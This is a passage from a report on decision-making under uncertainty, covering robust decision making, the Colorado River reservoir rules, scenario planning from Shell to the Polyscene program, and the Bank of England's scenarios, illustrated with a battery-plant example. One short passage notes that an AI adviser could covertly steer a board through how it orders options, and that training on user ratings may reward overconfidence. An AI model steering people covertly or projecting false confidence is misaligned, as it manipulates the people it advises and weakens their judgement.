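Under the simple error model used above, *k* equals the square of the correlation between estimates and true values. The best model in that tournament had a correlation of 0.74, which gives a *k* of about 0.55. As a rough guide, even an adviser that judged plans equally well should cut the winner's lead over the average plan by nearly half. The cut should probably be larger for a plant that will take years to pay off.

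### Testing plans against many futures

In 1982, while a British task force sailed to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at the American research organisation RAND challenged their combat-modelling colleagues to predict the war. Everyone knew which forces each side had, and the voyage left two months for the analysis. The modellers declined, saying their models were for insight, not prediction.

Arguments like this one led RAND researchers to ask how an unreliable model could still be useful. One answer is robust decision making, a method for finding a plan that does reasonably well across many futures instead of the best plan for one set of odds. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) presents it as a way to improve decisions without needing more accurate predictions.

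RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a cycle of four steps. The people involved first set out their goals, the plans they might adopt and what they are unsure about. Analysts then use a computer model to test each plan in many plausible futures. Next they search the results for conditions that make a plan fail. Finally, everyone weighs the trade-offs and either settles on a plan or changes one to fix its weakness and repeats the cycle.

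The US government used this kind of analysis to plan how to operate Lake Powell and Lake Mead, the Colorado River's two large reservoirs, after 2026. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Appendix E. DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), part of a draft environmental study, describes how the bureau tested each set of operating rules in 1,200 futures, which combined 400 possible sequences of river flow with three starting water levels. The bureau ranked the sets of rules by the share of futures in which they met a goal, such as keeping Lake Powell above 3,500 feet in every month until 2060.

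An algorithm then looked for the river conditions that best separated success from failure. Under one set of rules, Lake Powell would probably fall below 3,500 feet if the river's flow averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year over ten years. In the worst ten years on record, from 2012 to 2021, it averaged 11.8 million. A repeat of those years would probably make the rules fail, and officials can see this without agreeing on the odds of a drought.

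The share of futures in which a plan succeeds depends on which futures the analysts chose to include, so it is not a probability. A set with many droughts, for example, will favour plans built for droughts. The Bureau of Reclamation uses these shares only to rank the options, but a different mix of futures could change the ranking too. The failure threshold of 11.9 million acre-feet depends much less on the mix, so it is probably the better figure to show a board. The battery maker's adviser could look for similar thresholds by varying construction costs, cell prices and rivals' opening dates as well as demand, and listing the combinations in which the full plant does worse than the half plant.

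### Plans that are nearly as good but very different

If estimates are noisy, a plan that scores slightly below the top one may well be better. It may also suit the organisation better for reasons the model omits, such as avoiding a site that local people oppose. Modelling to generate alternatives, a method dating from 1979, searches for such plans.

Lombardi, an energy researcher at Delft University of Technology, describes a procedure in which the analyst first finds the cheapest plan, then decides how much extra cost is acceptable, say 5%. The computer then looks for a plan within the new budget that relies as little as possible on whatever the earlier plans used most, and repeats the search until it has many alternatives. In a workflow from Ruhr University Bochum (2025), the decision-makers take part in the modelling.

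Energy planners use the method because very different power systems can cost almost the same. For a fully renewable European electricity system, researchers found that spending 0.5% more than the minimum allowed a wide range of investments. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon applied the method to reaching net-zero emissions. One of their low-cost strategies cut emissions from electricity further and removed more carbon dioxide directly from the air, while another used more electricity and captured more carbon at its source. Decision-makers would not have seen this choice if they had been shown only the optimal plan.

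In the battery example, a board that accepts 20% less than the best expected value would keep any plan worth at least 92 million, so the half plant just qualifies. The adviser could then search outside the table for plans that meet the same threshold without depending on the company's own new factory, such as renting capacity or licensing the design. Carnegie Mellon University warns that a search has to be thorough or the alternatives will give a biased picture. This is especially true of searches by language models, which can easily reword one fashionable strategy five times. An adviser should therefore check that the alternatives really differ in spending, partners and assumptions.

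### Plans that can change course

The battery maker can also decide in stages. In an adaptive pathway, the organisation takes a first step, agrees in advance which readings of a few indicators will trigger a switch to another action, and then watches those indicators. The company could build the half plant and expand it if signed orders reach a set level by a set date. If a rival's cell price falls below a set figure first, the company would leave the spare land empty.

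Suppose the table's payoff of 180 million for the half plant under high demand excludes any later expansion. If expanding raised that payoff above 226 million, the staged plan would have a higher expected value than the full plant and would still lose only 80 million under low demand. An adviser that compares only fixed plans would overlook the staged plan.

The US government tested such triggers in a 2012 study of the Colorado basin. Every year, a simulated manager checked the two reservoirs' levels and the past five years of river flow. When these fell below set thresholds, the manager started the next measure on a list that included water reuse and desalination. Later research compared these adaptive plans with two fixed ones. Keeping to current management led to high regret in dry futures, and starting every measure regardless of conditions led to high regret in wet ones. The adaptive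 plans did better overall, but some still invested too little in the driest futures, because a few dry years look much the same whether or not a long drought follows.

In August 2026 the U.S. government adopted a staged plan for the Colorado River. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) announced a ten-year framework and detailed rules for only the first two years. The framework sets thresholds and ranges for later rules, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Future Colorado River Operations* (2026).

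This choice probably owed more to politics than to decision theory. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026) explains that the seven basin states had failed to agree on long-term rules after four years of talks. Staged plans suit organisations in that position, because people who disagree about 2036 may still accept a rule for next year. They suit a company less well if rivals can take the market while it monitors its indicators.

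### The case for recommending one plan

All of these methods take time, and most directors have little to spare. For the draft river study, the Bureau of Reclamation gave six training webinars, launched an interactive website and held three to six meetings for each type of resource that the rules might affect, from hydropower to fish. The states still didn't agree, but they were arguing about who should give up water, so this is hardly a fair test of the analysis. The Secretary of the Interior had to choose a plan anyway, and most boards also have to decide once the presentation ends.

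An adviser that lists three options neutrally when its analysis favours one leaves out something the board would want to know. It can also steer the board covertly, for example by placing the option it favours between two that nobody would choose. Directors can argue with an open recommendation much more easily than with a slanted list. However, people like receiving a single confident plan, so a developer who trains an adviser on users' ratings may end up rewarding confidence.

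On a question like the battery plant, an adviser should usually recommend one option, name the rule behind the choice, and state what would change the recommendation. For a company of ordinary means, the half plant looks like the better choice. It gives up 23 million in expected value, a difference that could easily be due to errors in the odds, but it cuts the worst loss from 250 million to 80 million. The adviser could add that the full plant is better for a company that can absorb the larger loss and has good reason to put the chance of low demand at 20% or less.

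## Scenarios: how they are built and what they do to judgement

The battery maker's forecasts and plans all rest on three levels of demand that somebody wrote down at the start. Scenario planning is a way of questioning that list. A group works out which forces could change its business, writes a few stories about how they might do so, and checks its plans against each story.

### Shell before the oil crisis

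The best-known scenario method comes from the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, describes how he and his colleagues developed it in the early 1970s, when Shell's planning system looked six years ahead and assumed that existing trends would continue. Wack argued that because forecasts are usually right, managers learn to rely on them, and the forecasts then fail when conditions change and accuracy matters most.

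His first attempt, for Shell's French company, combined two uncertainties: how much natural gas would be available, and whether France would open up its oil market. Two possibilities for each gave four scenarios, but they led only to obvious and conflicting strategies. A set of four scenarios for the whole group in 1971 was consistent and covered a wide range, but top managers could not see what to do with it.

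The team then studied what each oil-producing country wanted. It sorted the countries by how much oil they had and how much revenue they could usefully spend, and found that none had plenty of both. Saudi Arabia could raise production enormously, but it would earn more than it could usefully spend, so it would do better to leave some of the oil in the ground. Wack concluded that Middle Eastern output would not keep growing to meet demand, although the industry's plans assumed it would.

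He calls such facts predetermined elements, meaning events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet appeared. When heavy rain falls on the upper Ganges, people can expect high water at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares about a week later. For the battery maker, a rival's half-built factory is a predetermined element because it will almost certainly add to supply, whatever happens to demand.

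In September 1972 Shell's planners presented six scenarios in two families. In the A family, oil supplies ran short around 1975. In the B family, the world found enough oil. One B scenario required what the planners called three miracles: large oil finds in every region, producers willing to drain their reserves for their customers' benefit, and no war or accident that would call for spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30% chance of yielding the necessary oil. If there were three regions and the finds were independent, the chance of the first miracle alone would be 0.3³, or 2.7%.

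Managers seemed impressed, but over the following months no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios. In 1973 the planners treated a steep rise in oil prices as certain. They kept two "phantom" scenarios in which the rise came five or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing too early. The Arab oil embargo began that October.

Shell's 1973 scenarios are famous largely because they included a prediction that came true, although Harvard Business Review (2013) holds that scenario planning at Shell was never really about predicting the future. This is a single case, reported by the man who led the work, and companies whose scenarios missed the oil crisis had less reason to write about them.

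### From drivers to stories

Later textbooks turned the method into a routine. In the version by the business scholar Paul Schoemaker, a company starts with the decision it faces, lists the drivers that could affect it, and often picks the two most uncertain. The battery maker might choose how fast carmakers switch to electric models and whether a rival's cheaper chemistry works. Two possibilities for each give four combinations, and the planners write a story about how the present could lead to each one. Wack was disappointed by scenarios built from such combinations in France, so a lot depends on what the planners learn about the people whose actions shape the drivers.

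*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) collects five criteria from this literature for judging scenarios. For each criterion, the last column of the table below gives a battery story that would fail it.

| Criterion | Meaning | A story that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | The events could happen, even if they are unlikely | Carmakers triple their orders while sales of electric cars collapse |
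| Internally consistent | The parts fit together | Cells are scarce, yet every cell factory stands half idle |
| Relevant | The story bears on the decision | A new recycling label has no effect on sales or costs |
| Challenging | The story departs from what the organisation expects | Demand grows just as the directors assume |
| Different from the others | The stories differ in structure | Two stories reach the same price war by different routes |

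Wack didn't apply the fourth criterion to every scenario. He thought it essential to include a surprise-free one, close to what managers already expected, because people who see only unfamiliar futures tend to reject the whole set.

In *A Faster Way to Build Scenarios That Yield Strategic Insight*, Ramirez, Lang and colleagues start from the "ghost scenario", the future in which the company's present strategy would make sense. At Fazer, a Finnish food company, interviews with senior managers identified 15 assumptions behind its strategy, and 20 senior staff worked on eight of them in a two-day workshop. In one of the resulting scenarios, climate change badly damaged the crops that Fazer buys. Until then the team had seen climate mainly as a matter of cutting emissions.

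Language models helped with the research and wrote up the stories. Ramirez and colleagues estimate that AI cut the time to produce the written stories and videos by 50% at Fazer and 40% at Unum, the British arm of an American insurer. Two of the four authors work for those companies.

### Why planners leave out the odds

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a good scenario should be plausible rather than probable, because people use scenarios under deep uncertainty. Probabilities can also narrow a board's attention, since a board told that one story has a 60% chance will probably plan for that one and skim the others. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns against anchoring plans on comfortable futures that seem probable, and adds that preparations for difficult futures often serve well in easier ones. In a passage included in WikiEducator's *A brief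 history*, Kees van der Heijden, who also worked on Shell's scenarios, wrote that forecasting "produces answers" while scenario planning had made people ask the crucial questions.

The probabilities managers assign to scenarios also come from the same assumptions the scenarios should test. If Shell's managers had weighted the 1972 scenarios by their own beliefs, they would probably have favoured business as usual heavily, and the exercise would have changed nothing.

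This is a good argument for leaving the odds out at the start, but it doesn't follow that a company can do without them altogether. Wack's team considered the A family more likely, and discredited the three miracles by pointing out that they depended on a chain of unlikely events. A company that builds the full plant is betting against low demand, even if no one has written down a probability.

### Hundreds of simulated futures

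Traditional scenario projects can take six months or more and usually yield only three to five stories, so they are an obvious candidate for automation. *Design sketches* (February 2026), from the research organisation Forethought, includes a tool called "scenario planning on tap".

The user describes a situation and a possible action. The system fills in details, identifies the main actors, and simulates what happens step by step. At each step, language models simulate the actors' choices, as in a role-playing game, and a "game master" system determines the results. After hundreds of runs, the system analyses the patterns and reports how likely the main outcomes are and which moments led to one outcome rather than another. The battery maker could have models play carmakers, rivals and governments, then rerun the simulation with a different plant size.

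Forethought considers a basic version feasible already but admits that scenarios are hard to validate, since nobody can check one about 2030 until then. Developers could test the system on historical situations, using models whose training data stops before the outcome, or compare its short-term results with expert forecasts. Forethought says these checks would not fully settle whether the system captures real forces or only writes coherent stories. A bias in the game master would also distort everything that follows.

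As with repeated forecasts, more runs don't remove a shared bias. If 300 of 400 runs end in high demand, the random error in that 75% is only about two percentage points, but a game master that too often lets new factories open on schedule will skew all 400 runs. Runs of the same model may also resemble one another more than real futures would.

### Searching for every reachable outcome

Polyscene, the program that Abdelwahed and colleagues presented in October 2026, can build scenarios without a language model. An analyst writes down which events are possible, what must be true before each one, what each one changes and what each actor wants. The analyst also sets the maximum number of events in a story. A solver, a program that finds every combination allowed by a set of logical rules, then returns one story for each distinct outcome within that limit.

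The five criteria become rules for the solver. Every move has to connect to the rest of the story, and it has to further the actor's aims, prepare for a move that does, or respond to someone else's move. A story can't contain contradictions, such as an embargo by a cartel that has already split up. Something the organisation cares about must have changed by the end, and the outcome must differ from the expected one. Two routes to the same outcome count as one scenario.

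In a simplified version of Shell's problem with a limit of three events, the model allowed 14 sequences, including one in which nothing happened. Only two passed: a war that leads to an embargo, and a cartel that breaks up while the economy grows.

These rules exclude some futures that a board might want to see, including the surprise-free future that Wack considered essential. A crash followed by a full recovery could fail the relevance rule, because everything ends where it began.

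For the main test, the researchers set the starting date to 1 January 2021 and modelled China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, with 65 types of action. A script worked out the countries' relations mostly from a database of news events. The six countries form 15 pairs, any of which could go to war. Polyscene found eight outcomes within five events. Across these outcomes, five of the 15 pairs went to war.

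| Pair at war | How many of the eight outcomes include it | Did they fight by 1 January 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Iran and the US | 4 | Yes |
| Iran and Israel | 2 | Yes |
| Iran and Ukraine | 2 | No |
| Russia and the US | 2 | No |
| Russia and Ukraine | 1 | Yes |

Polyscene therefore listed all three wars that happened and two that did not. Five pairs drawn at random from the fifteen would include all three wars only about 2% of the time. But simply choosing the seven pairs that the starting data already rated as hostile or tense would have done nearly as well, since those seven include all three wars. The search improved on that list by dropping two pairs, China with the US and Russia with Israel.

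The researchers also built the model after the wars had happened, and they present the comparison as an illustration, not a standalone test. They count any exchange of strikes as a war, including the few days of fighting between Iran and the US in June 2025. No outcome combined the war in Ukraine with either of the other wars, although the wars overlapped in reality. But with a budget of seven events, Polyscene found an outcome that combined the war in Ukraine with the one between Iran and the US.

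A second test covered four shipping routes from the same starting date. For a European manufacturer whose parts come through the Suez Canal, one of three outcomes matched the diversion of container ships away from the Red Sea from December 2023. Another matched the week in March 2021 when the container ship *Ever Given* blocked the canal, but the researchers didn't count it because they had used that event to set the model's thresholds.

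Polyscene missed factory shutdowns, the consequence a manufacturer would care about most. In January 2024 Tesla, Volvo Cars, Suzuki and Michelin halted production at European plants because parts and materials were late. In the model, a factory stops only after a disruption, three late deliveries and two withdrawals from stock, which exceeds the limit of five events. Even raising the limit to seven produced no further outcomes for Suez.

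Some of the matches were right for the wrong reason. Polyscene's ships left the Suez route because of a blockage, but the actual cause was attacks. During a drought at the Panama Canal, the shipping company Maersk moved some cargo across the country by rail, but Polyscene's ships went through the Strait of Magellan because its model had no railway. Across the four routes, eight of the 12 outcomes did not happen.

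Polyscene doesn't rank futures by likelihood, but the budget still favours those that need few steps. The number of steps depends partly on how finely the analyst divides events. If the analyst had treated a month of late deliveries as one event, the factory stoppages might have fitted within the budget.

### What experiments have found

A match with history doesn't show that scenarios help people decide. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, find that most of the literature claims the method is effective but rarely offers robust evidence.

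*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated that quality themselves. *Overcoming strategic persistence* describes a laboratory game in which players had to change strategy to succeed. Analysing several scenarios helped them switch by strengthening their belief in a new strategy, though the effect depended on how well they had done before.

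*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) studied how experts judged real investment decisions. Three American transport agencies each held a workshop on investments such as highways, rail lines and ports, and invited executives, officials and other specialists to assess them over a 30-year horizon. The experts gave recommendations before the workshop and again after hearing about three or four scenarios. In two of the workshops, the researchers also compared the experts' views before and after they worked through a single scenario. They assigned the experts to scenarios at random within each type of organisation.

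After considering several scenarios together, the experts were, on average, neither more nor less confident. In the second workshop, they changed 198 of 285 judgements, but their average confidence was 81.1% before and 81.4% after. In the third, they became more willing to keep their options open. The share of recommendations to commit to specific projects, the least flexible choice, fell from 65% to 50%. Support for one of the more flexible choices rose from 12% to 23%.

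A single scenario shifted the experts' views in favour of investments that suited it. In the second workshop, when an investment was useful in an expert's scenario, 63% of the changes of view were favourable, compared with 47% across all investments. When an investment was wasteful in the scenario, 69% of the changes were unfavourable, compared with 53% overall. The scenarios were assigned at random, so receiving one was no evidence that its future was more likely.

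The workshops had no control group, so some of the changes may have come from a day of talking to other specialists. The third workshop's results came from only 27 experts, who gave 13 recommendations each, and the statistical test treated all 351 as independent. This makes the move towards flexibility look more certain than it is.

Abdelwahed and colleagues report mixed evidence that scenario planning counters bias, citing a 2023 review of reviews by Cordova-Pozo and Rouwette. These experiments are consistent with that. They offer some support for a modest shift towards flexible options, which would favour the half plant in the battery maker's case, but none of them tracked the outcomes of real decisions.

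### Do detailed stories inflate probabilities?

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that experts who imagined detailed routes to various political futures then judged each future more likely. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%. Open-minded experts were usually the better forecasters, but this exercise affected them most because they could find something convincing in every story.

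Each added detail makes a story less probable, since one more thing has to come true, but it can also make the story more convincing. Suppose an adviser puts the probabilities of high, medium and low demand at 50%, 30% and 20%. The director reads a vivid story about each, judges them one at a time, and raises the probabilities to 60%, 40% and 40%, which add up to 140%.

Dividing each number by 1.4 brings the total back to 100%, but it doesn't restore the original estimates. The chance of low demand is now 29%, because the estimate for that story rose the most. With that change, the full plant no longer has a higher expected value than the half plant.

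Scenario planners reply that they never asked for probabilities, so there are none to add up. They can also argue that managers often start with the opposite error. Directors who have never thought about low demand are in effect treating its chance as close to zero, and a story that raises that estimate improves their judgement. Wack's team faced roughly that problem at Shell.

Earlier experiments had conflicting results. According to Phadnis and colleagues, Schoemaker's MBA students gave wider ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less sure. In a 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek, undergraduates became more confident in forecasts of things like Chicago's murder rate. Only the second experiment had a control group. Neither tests Tetlock's claim directly, because confidence in a forecast is different from the probability people assign to a story.

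The planners' reply is convincing for a workshop meant to raise better questions, but weaker when a board has to choose. The transport experts' judgements shifted towards whichever scenario they read, even though it gave no probabilities, and the lack of numbers makes such a shift harder to notice.

A machine that produces hundreds of stories can give probabilities that add up. If every run in Forethought's design ends in exactly one outcome, the shares of runs for each outcome will always total 100%. Those shares could still be badly wrong, and adding them up, which exposed the problem in Tetlock's experts, would not reveal the error. Polyscene avoids the issue by giving no probabilities.

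The greater risk is that readers will overestimate how likely each scenario is. Suppose an adviser has 200 mutually exclusive scenarios with a combined probability of 80%. Their average probability is 0.4%. If a director gives each one a modest-looking 2%, the total comes to 400% instead of 80%.

Few directors would read 200 stories, so the adviser has to select some. Readers may take the number of stories about an event as a sign of how likely it is. In Polyscene's results, war between Russia and the US appears in two of the eight outcomes and war between Russia and Ukraine in only one. The difference comes from what fitted into five events.

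Tetlock's objection therefore applies mainly to the people who read such a machine's stories, and it grows stronger with every story they see. An adviser can generate hundreds of stories to search for outcomes that nobody had considered, but it should show the board only a few, one for each important outcome, all in about the same detail. Directors who want to estimate the odds should do so for all the outcomes at once, including "something else", with probabilities that add up to 100%. This prevents an impossible total, although they may still overestimate the odds of the most vivid story.

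## Combining scenarios with probabilities

A vivid story can make a future seem more likely than it is, but a board given only a probability can't tell what might prove it wrong. An organisation can use stories and probabilities together, and the Bank of England has tried several ways of doing so in public. Its Monetary Policy Committee sets the UK's main interest rate to keep inflation at 2%, and every quarter the Bank publishes the projections that inform the committee's decisions.

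### From fan charts to scenarios

The Bank's fan charts show possible paths for inflation, growth or unemployment as coloured bands that widen over the forecast period. The darkest band, in the middle, should contain the outcome 30 times in 100. Each of the two pairs of lighter bands around it should contain the outcome another 30 times, which makes 90 for the whole fan. In the other ten cases the outcome should fall outside the fan, and the chart doesn't show how far.

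Past forecast errors determine the fan's width. The committee also used to tilt the fan, placing more of it above the central line when members thought high inflation was the greater risk.

In late 2022 UK inflation peaked at 11.1%, more than eight percentage points above the Bank of England's forecasts from mid-2021. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) attributes about half of that error to energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine, and most of the rest to other global factors. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting in 2024 and recommended that it drop its fan charts and make more use of scenarios. He thought the charts had weak conceptual foundations, conveyed little that the Bank couldn't say more directly, and attracted little public attention.

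The Bank adopted scenarios and kept its charts, but the charts no longer tilt to show which way the committee thinks the risks lean. In July 2026 the committee judged that inflation was more likely to turn out above its central projection than below it, but readers had to learn this from the text and the scenarios.

Alan Taylor, a member of the committee, thinks fan charts deserve more credit. In *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026), he argues that they got a bad reputation partly because the central forecast was sometimes wrong and partly because they mixed a statistical record with ad hoc judgements. In his view, the uncertainty exists whether or not the Bank shows it in a chart.

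The central projection used to represent the committee's "best collective judgement", but is now a staff proposal that most members accept as a reasonable baseline. The Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2025) set scenarios beside it, and the February *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) updated them. February's baseline described an economy in which neither of two risks, persistent inflation and weak demand, had much effect.

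Then war in the Middle East pushed up energy prices. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for April contained three scenarios and no central projection. According to Taylor, the central projection had been left out only once before in recent memory, at the start of the pandemic. Inflation peaked at a little over 3.5% in Scenarios A and B, where the energy shock was fairly mild, and at over 6% in Scenario C, where prices rose sharply and stayed high.

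In *Bank of England sounds warning of interest rate hikes ahead*, Kelso (2026) opened with figures from Scenario C, the most extreme scenario: inflation of 6.2% and interest rates of 5.25%. Kelso then reassured readers that these figures were not a forecast. Taylor puts that scenario's energy prices at roughly the 95th percentile of what options markets then implied, so traders saw only about a 5% chance of higher prices.

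### One report in detail

The Bank of England brought back its central projection in July, and its November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) pairs that projection with two scenarios. The scenarios differ mainly in energy prices, consumer demand and second-round effects, in which higher inflation leads workers to seek higher wages and firms to raise prices again.

| | Weaker demand | Central projection | Adverse inflation |
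|---|---|---|---|
| Energy prices | As futures markets imply | As futures markets imply | Oil about 30% above the central projection, gas a little over 50% |
| Second-round effects | None | Fairly strong | Stronger |
| Growth in the year to late 2027 | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Inflation in late 2027 | 3.6% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| Inflation in late 2029 | 1.2% | 1.8% | 2.2% |

All three columns assume that Bank Rate follows the path implied by financial markets, rising from 4% to about 4.9% by the end of 2027. The inflation figures therefore show what would happen if the committee followed that path whatever the economy did.

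To see how the rate might need to change, the staff apply two formulas to each column. The first uses an economic model to find the path that best keeps inflation near its target, output near the economy's capacity, and interest rates steady. Under this formula, the average rate is 0.7 percentage points higher in the adverse scenario than in the central projection, and 0.5 points lower in the weaker-demand scenario. The second formula ignores the direct effect of energy prices on inflation, and its rates are only 0.3 points higher and 0.2 points lower. Switching from the first formula to the second therefore narrows the gap between the two scenarios from 1.2 points to 0.5.

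Each calculation also assumes that policymakers know which future is coming. In practice, they have to choose a rate that would be tolerable in several possible futures. The Bank of England's July *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) cites staff analysis suggesting that guarding against high inflation that never arrives can do less harm than doing too little about high inflation that does. This is close to comparing how much policymakers would regret each mistake. In November the committee raised Bank Rate to 4%, with one of its nine members voting for 4.25%.

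Regular publication lets readers check whether similar shocks have similar effects from one report to the next. July's adverse scenario also had oil about 30% above the central projection, with gas about 60% above. In both reports, the adverse scenario put inflation about a year ahead 1.5 points above the central projection and growth 0.2 points below it. An AI adviser that writes new scenarios every quarter should likewise give similar shocks similar effects, or explain why the effects have changed.

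### The case for keeping a central forecast

Former committee members quoted in Central Banking's *BoE’s scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members* support the Bank's approach as suited to very uncertain times. Bank staff say that scenarios have made room for a range of views on the committee. But each side can also use a scenario to defend the position it already holds. While the committee was debating how fast to cut rates, the consultancy Continuum Economics described two entrenched camps, each relying on a different scenario.

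Taylor objects mainly to scenarios without a baseline. Readers can't judge how far a scenario departs from the baseline unless they know what the baseline is. An error in the baseline also carries over into every scenario built on it. He warns that if the central bank doesn't publish a most likely path, markets and commentators will supply their own.

He also cites Charles Goodhart, a former committee member, who said that people who see an odd number of scenarios tend to take the middle one as the forecast. In April that would have been Scenario B, but Taylor worked out that a traditional central forecast would have fallen between A and B.

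In April's scenarios, energy prices and second-round effects also both worsened from A to C, so readers could not tell how much each contributed. Taylor shows all nine combinations of three energy paths and three strengths of second-round effects. Energy prices account for most of the differences in the first year. The strength of second-round effects matters mainly in the second and third years, so early inflation figures would be little help in judging how strong those effects would be.

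For a company, a grid like this is probably best as an appendix. The battery maker's adviser could work out all the combinations of carmakers' demand and a rival's success, show the board three, and keep the rest in case a director asks which of the two factors caused a bad outcome.

### Do the scenarios cover the main risks?

A set of scenarios can look varied and still leave out much of what might happen. *Making scenarios add up* (Brignone, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes how Bank staff check for this with a method called scenario synthesis.

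The method needs a reference distribution, which is a set of probabilities for the outcome from a source such as a survey, a statistical model or market prices. It also needs each scenario as a distribution. Scenario C, for example, becomes a range of inflation rates, each with the probability it would have if C's story were true. If *f₁*, *f₂* and *f₃* are the scenarios' distributions, the computer then chooses weights *w₁*, *w₂* and *w₃*, which add up to 1, so that *w₁f₁* + *w₂f₂* + *w₃f₃* is as close as possible to the reference.

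The battery maker could do a small version by hand. Suppose its sales managers put the chances of low, medium and high demand at 20%, 30% and 50%, and the adviser estimates how likely each level is in each of its three stories.

| Story | Low demand | Medium demand | High demand | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmakers switch fast | 0% | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Sales grow steadily | 10% | 60% | 30% | 25% |
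| A rival's cheaper battery succeeds | 70% | 20% | 10% | 25% |
| Weighted total | 20% | 30% | 50% | 100% |

With these weights, the stories match the managers' probabilities exactly. Without the story about the rival, no weighting could give low demand a probability above 10%. The managers put it at 20%, so the board would know that the set of stories was incomplete.

Brignone and colleagues took their reference for April's inflation scenarios from a survey of UK firms. Scenario B received nearly two-thirds of the weight, C about a third and A almost none. The combination covered 99% of the risks in each part of the reference they examined, meaning that 99 in 100 outcomes drawn from that part would look consistent with the scenarios. Without C, coverage fell to 87–89%.

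The staff conclude that all three scenarios are needed. But the comparison they report leaves out only C, and A has so little weight that it can have contributed very little. A may matter more against the other reference distributions they tried.

The results were different for interest rates, where the reference came from options prices. C received two-fifths of the weight, and A and B shared the rest. A and B alone covered 41% of the risks in the upper part of the range, and adding C raised this to 94%. The weights of the three scenarios therefore depend on which outcome the staff look at. The staff are now working on a version that handles inflation, growth and interest rates together.

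The weights only measure how well each scenario fits one reference, so they are not the chances of each scenario. C's weight of about a third doesn't conflict with Taylor's 95th percentile, because his figure describes energy prices and the weight measures how well C's inflation range fits what firms expected.

The coverage figures also stop at the 10th and 90th percentiles, so they exclude the most extreme outcomes on either side. A company that could go bankrupt from one bad outcome would care most about these extremes, which the 99% figure leaves out.

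Another weakness is that the method compares scenarios with what people already believe. In 1972 it would probably have given little weight to Shell's oil-crisis scenarios. Beliefs can also change quickly. The Bank used this method to help choose July's projections, and inflation in the adverse scenario peaked at 4.5% in the second quarter of 2027. By November the central projection for that quarter was 4.9%. Staff should probably treat a low weight as a reason to re-examine a scenario, not to delete it.

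### Questions that show which future is arriving

Few companies have a survey or an options market to compare their scenarios with. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) propose another way to connect scenarios with probabilities. Planners write scenarios for the distant future, then work out what should happen in the next year or two if each one is under way. They turn these signs into clusters of precise questions for forecasters to answer. The answer to a single question is weak evidence about a whole scenario, but if most of the answers in one cluster start moving the same way, the organisation has an early warning.

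A good question has different answers in different stories. Suppose the question is whether a large carmaker will order the rival's cheaper battery by December. The adviser puts the chance at 60% if the rival's story is true and 10% in each of the other two. If the board is willing to treat the weights in the table as the chances of the three stories, the overall chance of an order is 0.5 × 10% + 0.25 × 10% + 0.25 × 60%, or 22.5%.

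| | Chance of the rival's story | Chance of low demand | Expected value, full plant | Expected value, half plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 25% | 20% | 115 million | 92 million |
| If a carmaker orders | 67% | 48% | −24 million | 26 million |
| If none does | 13% | 12% | 155 million | 111 million |

An order would turn the full plant from the best choice into a losing one. A board that maximises expected value could wait until December, then build the half plant if there has been an order and the full plant if not. This would average about 126 million before the cost of waiting, compared with 115 million for committing to the full plant now. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than about 11 million. A question about total car sales might be easier to forecast, but its answer would not help the board decide if it is equally likely in all three stories.

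The signs in a cluster are often related. If a second carmaker orders the rival's battery only because the first one did, the adviser should give the second order less weight than the first.

*Conditional Trees* (2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a way to find informative questions. The institute asked specialists in AI and some superforecasters which events before a given date would most change their minds about a long-term risk. The answers form a tree in which each question depends on what has happened so far. The battery maker's tree might start with whether the carmaker places its order. If the order comes, the next question could be whether the rival can produce at scale. If the order doesn't come, the next question could be whether carmakers are signing long contracts for the existing kind of battery.

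The institute tested the method on whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. A small panel of superforecasters estimated how much the answer to each question would change their forecasts. On average, the questions from the trees that would resolve by 2030 were about nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. This measures how useful the panel expected the answers to be, and nobody will know for decades whether following those questions made the long-range forecasts more accurate.

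RAND's 2026 advice fits with both methods, since it recommends using forecasts to structure scenarios rather than as single estimates to optimise around. In the battery maker's case, the best choice changes when the chance of low demand is about 28%, so a forecast of 20% is a poor basis for a plan, but it is a good reason to write a careful story about low demand and look for early signs of it. Where two competent forecasters disagree widely, the board may want a story for each forecast.

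Some early signs come too late to help. According to Taylor, the Bank might wait a year or more for clear evidence of second-round effects, and interest rates take time to work. For each sign, an adviser should give the date by which it is likely to appear and the date by which the organisation has to act. If the organisation has to act before the sign is likely to appear, the board needs a plan that can withstand either outcome.

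### What an AI adviser can take from this

An AI adviser can maintain a system like this far more cheaply than a central bank can. Asking 20 questions under each of three stories produces 60 conditional forecasts, which would cost about $480 at the price Alexander paid. A company could afford to repeat them every month.

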